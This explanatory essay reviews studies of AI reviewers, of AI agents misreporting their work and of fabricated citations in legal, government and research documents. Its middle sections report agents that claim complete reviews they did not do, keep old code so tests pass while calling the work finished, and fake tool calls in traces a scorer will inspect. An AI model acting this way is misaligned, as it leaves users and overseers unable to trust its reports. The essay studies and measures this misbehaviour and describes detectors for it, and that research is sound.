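In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could search the web and open the papers' supplementary files and code.

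On average, 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48% for the human reviewer the scientists rated best on each paper and 36% for the one they rated worst. The AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to be more significant than those of the best human reviewers. But only 82–86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the best human reviewers'.

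The study design probably favors the AI reviewers. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and often included minor points, which lowered their percentage. In total, the best human reviewers received about twice as many fully positive ratings as GPT-5.2. The AI criticisms also came in a fixed format with quotations and comments, and this presentation may itself have raised their ratings for evidence.

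AI reviewers repeated one another more than people did. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another reviewer of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of AI pairs and 3% of human pairs. Part of this gap arises because AI reviewers listed fewer criticisms. Two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81 (11%). But the scientists also noted the repetition in 28 of their comments.

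About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of these were correct. The three AI reviewers together criticised most of the same parts of the papers as the human reviewers, but made less than half of the same specific points. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful as an addition to human reviewers than as a replacement for them.

The most common complaint was that AI reviewers did not know a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. A scientist replied that CERN keeps this material internally and does not expect authors to publish it.

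In 37 comments, the scientists objected that an AI reviewer had called something missing when the paper contained it. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in its data, although the paper gave the correction in an equation. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents lose such details when they summarise long files to save space. Anyone who receives an AI review should therefore check its claims about missing information against the paper, and not assume that it has found every real gap.

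The scientists most often praised the AI reviewers for scrutinising statistics and reading code. Code gives a reviewer something to check besides the prose, as do the logs that some AI auditors receive with an agent's report. In one physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the text with the submitted code and found that the paper described its central formula inconsistently, so readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had used. The scientist who judged this criticism was impressed and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it would take too much time.

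## What AI agents report compared with what they did

GPT-5.2 found the fault in the physics paper by comparing the text with the code. Readers can similarly check an agent's final report against its trace. A statement in the report is an overclaim if the trace contradicts it, as when the agent says it read a file that it never opened.

### One heavy user's account

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described agents that oversell incomplete work. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, then recent models, on large and difficult tasks. The models often stopped early, said they had finished, and left out or played down what they had skipped. They tended to skip the harder parts, whose absence was not immediately obvious. Their reports contained long lists of completed steps, sometimes with tick marks.

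In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

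Greenblatt calls this behaviour "apparent-success-seeking", which means trying to look as if one has done well, possibly at the expense of doing well. He thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, where graders reward work that looks finished, much as hurried people can reward convincing wrong answers. He suspects the behaviour is a jumble of habits that happened to score well in training, and doesn't think the models are sabotaging their work or following a deliberate plan.

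AI reviewers helped him, but the agents' write-ups sometimes convinced them too. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's score could be a poor guide to progress. Reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating when he had not told them what kind to look for.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for future models as his tasks were for the models of early 2026, so a new model that does the old tasks honestly would not be enough to confirm them. On tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree, he thought similar behaviour would very likely persist.

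These are mainly one person's impressions, and his use of AI is unusual. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on work other than ordinary programming, and he expects the problem to be much rarer for people who work closely with an agent on typical coding tasks. He did not count how many reports were accurate or inaccurate.

An AI company employee who replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* already knew that models misrepresent their work but had thought it was rarer. The employee argued that models do this out of simple learned habits, not a persistent strategy, and that this makes the problem easier to detect and measure. Greenblatt agreed with much of this.

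A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess its work accurately. A model that lacks the skill to judge its own work may report success simply because it has missed its mistakes. Greenblatt accepts that many of his examples could involve a lack of skill. The blog post *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* takes nearly the opposite view, that some kinds of incompetence are a reason to worry more about AI.

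The main evidence that the models didn't simply lack skill is that they usually admitted the gap as soon as Greenblatt asked about it. But asking can also suggest that a problem exists. When he asked models to look for problems, they sometimes assumed there had to be one, and once a model kept asking where the problem was when none existed. An admission is good evidence that a model knew about a gap only if the same model, when asked about finished work, would have said it was finished.

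Many other users describe agents that misreport their actions. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for descriptions of agents departing from what users expected. The model extracted 6,623 failures. In 679 of them (10.3%), the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had failed to update one of 15 files after reporting that it had updated them all.

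People tend to post about failures that annoy them and can post only about those they notice, so the 10.3% doesn't measure how often agents misreport their actions. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of different failures. The failures users considered most serious were generally the ones they thought hardest to notice, and these included misreported actions.

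### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of the behaviour Greenblatt described. Agents review one of five sets of files and write a one-page brief. The sets are a billing service that needs a security audit (100 files), an infrastructure configuration (100), payments software awaiting release (221), a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and a software team's backlog (519). Each set contains one to four planted errors, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

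The agents could have read everything, because they had working tools and even the largest set would have filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the commercial models. The instructions put no pressure on them to cheat and included a request to report how they had scoped their review.

Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial models in their makers' own software and four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Eleven models attempted all five tasks 20 times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code and attempted the other two 20 times each, for a total of 1,140 runs.

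To find out what an agent had read, the researchers identified every line that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of any tool the agent used, including a search. Seeing only the file's name did not count. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files and decided whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted a gap or said nothing about it.

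In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and did not mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. An agent's claim to have read everything is therefore weak evidence that it did. Even if the agent also claimed a complete review in all 366 runs that touched every file, fewer than half of such claims (366 of 775) would have been true.

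The table gives the results for seven of the models. The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
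| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok 4.6 made few false claims, but two thirds of its incomplete reviews included no mention that they were incomplete. Counting only false statements would have made it look like the most honest model.

The rule for what counts as touching a file is lenient, so an agent could skim most of the files, claim to have read them all in full, and still not count as overclaiming. Agents read every unique line in only 19.3% of runs, and in 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, they read less than half the lines.

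The 67.9% rate, however, applies to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

The AI judge did not affect that figure, because software alone determined which files an agent had touched. The 80.4% does depend on the judge, which had to interpret vague statements such as "I reviewed the repository", which only some readers might take as a claim to have read every file. But the judge's task was fairly easy, because it only had to compare what an agent wrote with a list of files, not follow an argument or assess the quality of the review.

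Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted errors, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file. This comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, so the ratio is only approximate. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, probably in part because many admissions came from the proof review, where the errors were hardest to find.

The agents missed errors mostly because they had not read the relevant lines, regardless of what they said afterwards. They reported 83.2% of the errors when they had read all the evidence for them and 1.8% when they had not. An agent that admits it skipped some lines doesn't find more errors by doing so, but the reader then knows that someone still has to check those lines.

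Agents can also open a file without checking its contents. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to approve, it sometimes restated the bad step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also wrote in these reports that every step had a justification, although the flawed step had none and was the only such step. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and described the version it expected. The test would not count such a report as an overclaim, because the model had opened the file.

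Smyth and colleagues found that, within both the Claude and GPT families, stronger and weaker models were about equally likely to mislead once a review was incomplete. This suggests that a lack of skill is not the main cause of the false claims, since more capable models would then admit gaps more often. It could still explain some of them, because an agent may lose track of which of 519 documents it has opened.

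OpenAI has already tried to train this behaviour away. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, the company trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. Training models to admit that they can't do a task may not teach them to admit that they haven't finished one they could do.

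### Dividing the work among subagents

An agent can split a long review among subagents, which are other agents it starts to do parts of the work. Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
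| Share of incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews, of 600 | 276 | 183 |

The researchers conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty. That is right for incomplete reviews, but readers of the reports would still be better off with subagents, because fewer reviews were incomplete and the number of misleading reviews therefore fell by a third. Admissions of a gap fell proportionally more, from 66 to 12.

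If a subagent skips some files but reports that it finished, the main agent may repeat that claim in its final report with no evidence that it is false. The combined trace still contradicts the report. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

Comparing a report with its trace also works only if the agent can't alter the trace. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their traces. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 traces.

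### Reports from real coding sessions

OverclaimBench measures one kind of false claim on tasks that researchers designed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead used SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. They compared 435 agent reports with the records of the preceding work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records supported.

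Yang and colleagues do not claim that this rate holds for coding agents in general, or even for all of SWE-chat. The developers were early adopters working on public projects, and sessions they abandoned may be missing. The true rate in these 435 reports could be higher, because the researchers left claims unresolved when the records held too little evidence to judge them. Of the 162 affected reports, 100 contained more than one unfaithful claim, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the report.

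To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, the researchers used a separate sample of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fell into more than one category.

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success, such as calling unfinished work complete | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count or test result | 13.3% |
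| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

Overstated success may make up a smaller share of the errors that nobody notices than of those that users catch, because a user soon finds out that a feature doesn't work but may never question a wrong explanation of why it failed earlier.

In one session, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user complained, the agent found that its code discarded every instruction to create a table, because each block of instructions began with a comment.

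The agent had edited the code, so a trace that recorded only its edits would have supported the report. Many of the other cases also involved real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and wrote "Done". Evidence that an agent did something doesn't establish that it achieved what it claims.

Dealing with a false claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The recorded times exclude the time users spent reading and thinking before each reply. They include repairs to the work itself, which users would have needed even if the agent had reported the problem honestly.

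Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trace. Its instructions draw on the categories in the table. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same reports and traces and asked it simply to find unfaithful claims. They scored both on 2,356 claims whose faithfulness their own annotations had settled.

| | Baseline | FaithDetector |
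|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 60% | 87% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 79% | 91% |

The two sets of results imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. About 3% of the claims that FaithDetector did not flag were unfaithful. The baseline missed two fifths of the unfaithful claims even though it had the trace, which fits Greenblatt's experience that AI reviewers do better when they know what to look for.

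One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference and the baseline did not. But FaithDetector also flagged an agent's statement that an installation command had created a certain file. The command normally creates that file and had run successfully, but the agent had not checked that the file was there.

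The scores may be somewhat too high because they exclude claims that the annotators could not settle, and a user would have to deal with alarms about those claims too. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Agents that write research papers can report a real result as if it came from a different experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in papers from *Into the Unknown*, a test in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. The test's organisers released the agents' files along with the 135 papers.

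An AI judge had already checked the papers for integrity and passed only 21. It rarely found outright cheating, such as results written directly into the code, which caused failures in 1% of the relevant checks. Far more often, the paper did not match the work. Paper and code differed in 52% of the checks that compared them. One agent claimed 400 rounds of training when its logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten repetitions of an experiment after running nine.

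Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Of these, 211 were reported results, and 53 of those lacked proper support. For 47 of the 53, the value appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measurement or run. The other 6 had no support anywhere in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

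One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from a baseline run. Another reported a standard deviation as an error rate. Both numbers look normal until someone checks where they came from, as do the figures from the wrong period that Lijo planted in company briefs.

Some of the 47 may still be inventions, because the agents' files contain so many numbers that a made-up one will often match something by chance. When the researchers slightly altered numbers from the papers, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry in the files. A few of the 47 matched only an unrelated line, such as a record of how many seconds a step took. A match with a closely related result is better evidence of a mix-up, but the labels alone aren't enough to tell mix-ups from inventions.

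Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test of whether it is supported, because the search would have accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. An AI verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, did better when given the surrounding text and the three closest matches, but it still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers.

### More recent models

OverclaimBench does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, but *Into the Unknown* does, and both did better there than their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 passed on 4 and Opus 5 on none. In the checks that compared a paper with its code, GPT-6 Astra never failed and Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the time, while the six agents with no passing papers failed 56–84% of the time.

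This is the direction Greenblatt forecast, but GPT-6 Astra itself judged the papers, including its own. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of them again. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6, but both rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest. The pass rates clearly depend on the judge, but a bias towards its own work is unlikely to explain all of GPT-6 Astra's lead.

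The researchers also wrote a program, with no AI model in it, that tries to trace each number to the right result in the agent's files. It succeeded for 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 14% of Opus 5.5's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 may correctly report its headline numbers, which the AI judge checks, and be less careful with the rest.

Part of this gap probably comes from the program. Overall, it certifies only about a third of the numbers that people can trace, but it certifies 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, so it can miss at most 24% of them. It must therefore work better on some agents' files than on others, perhaps because of how the agents label their results. The researchers looked for such a difference and found none, but they had sampled certified and uncertified numbers in fixed proportions, which would tend to hide it.

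A paper can be wrong even when all its numbers match its files. In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra presented failed runs as a finding. The runs had really happened, but an output limit had caused the failures, and tracing the numbers to the files would not have exposed it.

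## Fabricated citations in court filings, official reports and research

Most failures in AI-written work are not known outside the organisation that used it. Court filings are an exception, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up each other's sources and judges often publish what went wrong. Fabricated citations are therefore among the best documented failures of polished AI work, though not necessarily the most common.

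The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*. A passenger sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury on a flight, and in 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find these decisions. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. When the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the decisions, they filed texts that ChatGPT had also made up. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the court imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "conscious avoidance" of the truth.

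### Counting the court cases

In April 2025 Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, began compiling a database of such cases to find out whether they were a real problem. The count rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had reached 1,459 by May 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

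Charlotin includes a decision if the court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found, or implied, that someone had relied on material AI had made up. He leaves out mere allegations of invented material, but includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. He does not try to cover every fake citation. The entries include invented cases, false quotations, real cases that a filing misdescribed and cases that a higher court had overturned. Many of the decisions ended in a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

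Some entries have weaker evidence than others. In a Kansas case from January 2026, the court did not establish whether anything in the filing was invented, and Charlotin relied on his own citation-checking software, which identified at least two invented items. He promotes that software on the same page, so he has some interest in making the problem look large, though he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

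People who represent themselves account for most of the US entries. On 12 October 2026, Vaquill counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The rest involved experts, judges, prosecutors and others. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found almost the same split, with 160 cases involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers have therefore grown about as fast as the rest, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

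Pfefferkorn also found that half of the 129 firms and offices in her sample were lawyers working alone, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Lawyers at small firms have fewer colleagues to check a draft and less money for research tools, so they may well make more of these errors. But the sample can't show this unless we also know what share of all court filings comes from small firms.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the decline to better AI models and tools.

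The fall is probably due in part to a delay in finding decisions. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, 1,390 of the 2,334 decisions come from 2026 and 944 from earlier. But in mid-December 2025, the database held only 690. Even if courts issued another 75 in the last two weeks of that year, Charlotin must have found nearly 180 older decisions after mid-December. He will presumably find more from autumn 2026 too.

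The delay doesn't explain everything, because the database is growing more slowly. It gained about five entries a day between late May and 10 October, and between three and four a day over the next six weeks. Unless Charlotin has been searching less, courts have probably been issuing fewer of these decisions. Courts often rule months after a filing, so any effect of better models would appear in the count late.

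### Where the checking failed

In the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*, a wife asked the court to reopen the divorce, and the trial judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order. When a judge signs an order that the winning side drafted, an invented case can pass from a lawyer's document into a court's ruling without anyone looking it up.

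The wife pointed out the invented cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief containing 11 more citations that were invented or irrelevant, including an invented case cited to support a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges thought the filings looked like the work of generative AI, but they did not establish that they were.

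The husband's lawyer and the trial judge could both have caught the error, but the opposing side, which had the strongest reason to look, found it. Someone who couldn't afford to appeal would have had to live with the ruling. Judges may also introduce such errors themselves. In a January 2026 case from the high court of the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Charlotin lists a judge as the person who used AI and records four invented cases.

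In England, an invented precedent passed a senior official's review before any court saw it. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had decided to charge a boy, now 14, over an alleged offence when he was 11, and his solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case. Her written reasons referred three times to *R v J*, a decision that does not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

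The error emerged only after the CPS sent the written reasons to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, nearly six months later and 13 days before the hearing. The prosecutor then said she had meant a different, real decision from 15 years earlier. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled on 29 October that the error did not change the outcome. Rose notes in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) that the CPS had previously cited a fictitious case.

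AI use in this case is reported but not proved. The Guardian understands that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. According to Закон і Бізнес's *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Guardian's story, the CPS said its staff do not use AI to make legal decisions and that a person must check anything AI produces. The CPS also reminded staff to take case law only from reliable legal sources. If the Guardian is right, a ban on chatbots would not have prevented the error, because many search engines now put AI text above their results.

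The earlier CPS case, an extradition appeal, shows how copying can spread an invented source. According to Legal Futures, the CPS cited two non-existent authorities in its written grounds in 2025. A junior barrister copied them into a second document, and nobody identified them when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed. The barrister later questioned them within the prosecution team, shortly before the other side also questioned them. The prosecution then left them out of its main written argument without saying they were false. Managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same CPS lawyer.

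An invented citation does not by itself prove that someone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a defence lawyer in a criminal appeal had cited two cases that do not exist. She admitted that she had not checked them properly and could not explain how they had got into her brief, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of it. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the matter to the official who handles lawyers' discipline, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

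The court did not determine where the citations came from. Her denial may be true even if AI produced them, because it covers only the writing of the brief, not the research. She could have copied them from a search result or someone else's document. Their source made little difference to the court, since lawyers have to verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

The company Axis Intelligence included *State v. Smith* in its public list of 48 documented AI incidents, although the judgment did not establish where the false citations came from and the list's published rules exclude such judgments. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system involved, a claim the judgment does not support.

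Vaquill found that the database describes the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. Some of these lawyers may have admitted using AI without naming the product, so the figure doesn't mean that AI use is in doubt in all 466. But with so many product names missing, the database can't show which products cause the most errors.

Counts of British cases also depend on what they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which includes both confirmed and suspected cases, reached 100 in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases from 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. Both counts miss cases in lower courts that never publish their decisions.

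Some of those 25 cases did not involve citations. In one, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep and obtain the longest possible sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. In another of the 25, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. People with no legal training seem to cause most of the British errors, often in employment tribunals, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

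### Sanctions and verification rules

American courts have imposed very different penalties on lawyers who filed fabricated citations, partly because they consider what a lawyer did after someone noticed the fabrication. The cases below come from Vaquill's summary of the court orders.

| Case | After the problem surfaced | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | The lawyers made misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
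| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | The lawyer, who already knew, did not tell the court and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension of a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–2026) | The fake cases disappeared from the filing, but the claims they supported stayed | $110,204, the largest sum in any US entry involving a lawyer |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | The lawyer was not fully candid | $2,500 |
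| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | The lawyers filed a correction without disclosing that they had used AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

In the last two cases, one judge wrote that candour would probably have earned a lighter penalty, and the other wrote that it might have. The prospect of a lighter penalty gives lawyers more reason to report errors they know about than to look for errors.

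Most penalties are small. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. Suppose that checking a brief costs a lawyer $400 in time and that leaving it unchecked carries a 5% chance of a $3,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $150, so a lawyer who considered nothing else would not check. Lawyers also care about their reputation and the harm to their clients, but low expected penalties may help explain why warnings have not ended the problem.

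Lawyers sometimes cite fake cases even after a personal warning. In April the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to repeat the mistake and then, a justice noted, cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", as Scientific American reports in *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. A more direct remedy is to remove the lawyer from the case. A federal judge in Massachusetts did this to a California lawyer who had used fictitious citations in three filings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

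US federal court rules already make the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. In 2024 the American Bar Association said that senior lawyers must set clear policies on AI, but that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. One state has since changed its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered requiring a certificate for AI use but decided against it.

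A certificate, like the Alabama lawyer's promise, mainly gives the court another statement to trust. Some judges have asked for something they can inspect. In January 2026 a federal court in Montana told a self-represented man to file paper copies of every authority he cited, according to Charlotin's database. Copies can also be fake, as they were in *Mata*, but forging a whole decision is more deliberate than failing to check a reference. A fake copy also gives the other side more text to check for mistakes.

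English judges have threatened much heavier penalties. In June 2025 the High Court warned that lawyers who misuse AI could face public criticism, contempt proceedings or referral to the police. Both CPS cases came to court after that warning.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Lawyers can buy AI research tools that search a database of real cases before answering. These tools should invent fewer cases than a chatbot that answers without searching, but Magesh and colleagues found error rates of 17% to 33% in products from the two main legal publishers, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. UNC Law Library and Pfefferkorn cite the study to rebut claims that such tools don't hallucinate.

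Those figures come from tests run in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, so they describe products that are now more than two years old. The rates also include any answer that was wrong or that cited a source which did not support it. Many of those answers cited real cases, so the rates do not mean that up to a third of the cases these tools cite are made up.

Legal research tools still appear in court orders. Among the 117 US entries that name a tool, Vaquill counts about 57 that mention ChatGPT or a GPT model and between 30 and 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which products are more reliable, because they don't account for how often lawyers use each one. In April 2026 a lawyer told a federal appeals court that he had used CoCounsel, which Thomson Reuters sells, and the court warned that risks remain even with tools from trusted providers.

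The errors also seem to be getting harder to see. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law, as Calvert (2026) reports in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. One would expect such errors from tools that retrieve real cases. The case name and number will be correct, so a reader has to open the decision to find that the quotation is not in it.

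### Consultancies and governments

A report to a government usually has no opponent whose job is to check its sources. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on the computer system that penalises people on benefits. The fee was about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. He first became suspicious when he saw a book credited to a colleague on a subject outside her field.

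Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the new version, the firm disclosed that it had used a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it did not publicly confirm that AI had produced the false references. The department said the corrections did not change the recommendations. That may be true, but a client who learns that some of the evidence was invented has reason to ask how much the recommendations depended on evidence.

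The firm's own review missed the error, as did the department that paid for the work. Rudge caught it because he happened to know what his colleague wrote about. Another reader could have found the error by searching for the title, but would first have needed a reason to doubt it.

Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (June 2026) that KPMG, another large consultancy, had published a document with the same kind of fault. In the story, GPTZero warns that invented citations are on the rise, though it sells software for detecting AI text and so benefits from such concern. Invented references make AI a likely explanation for the errors, but after *State v. Smith* a reader should not treat them alone as proof.

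In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of childhood disease that cited hundreds of sources. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of them did not exist. The epidemiologist named as first author of one, a paper on anxiety in teenagers, said she had not written it. The White House attributed the errors to formatting, and the government issued a corrected version.

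Reporters also noticed that some web addresses in the reference list contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds to its citations. The marker is better evidence of AI use than an invented title, because a person typing a reference from memory would have no reason to include it. But it shows only that text from a chatbot reached the reference list, not whether AI also wrote the arguments or whether officials chose their conclusions first and looked for sources afterwards.

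### Invented references in research papers

With research papers, unlike court cases, an investigator can check every reference in a large collection, including those that nobody has complained about. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers, where researchers post work before formal review, and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. The number of references to works that don't exist rose sharply after language models came into wide use. By a conservative estimate, there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone.

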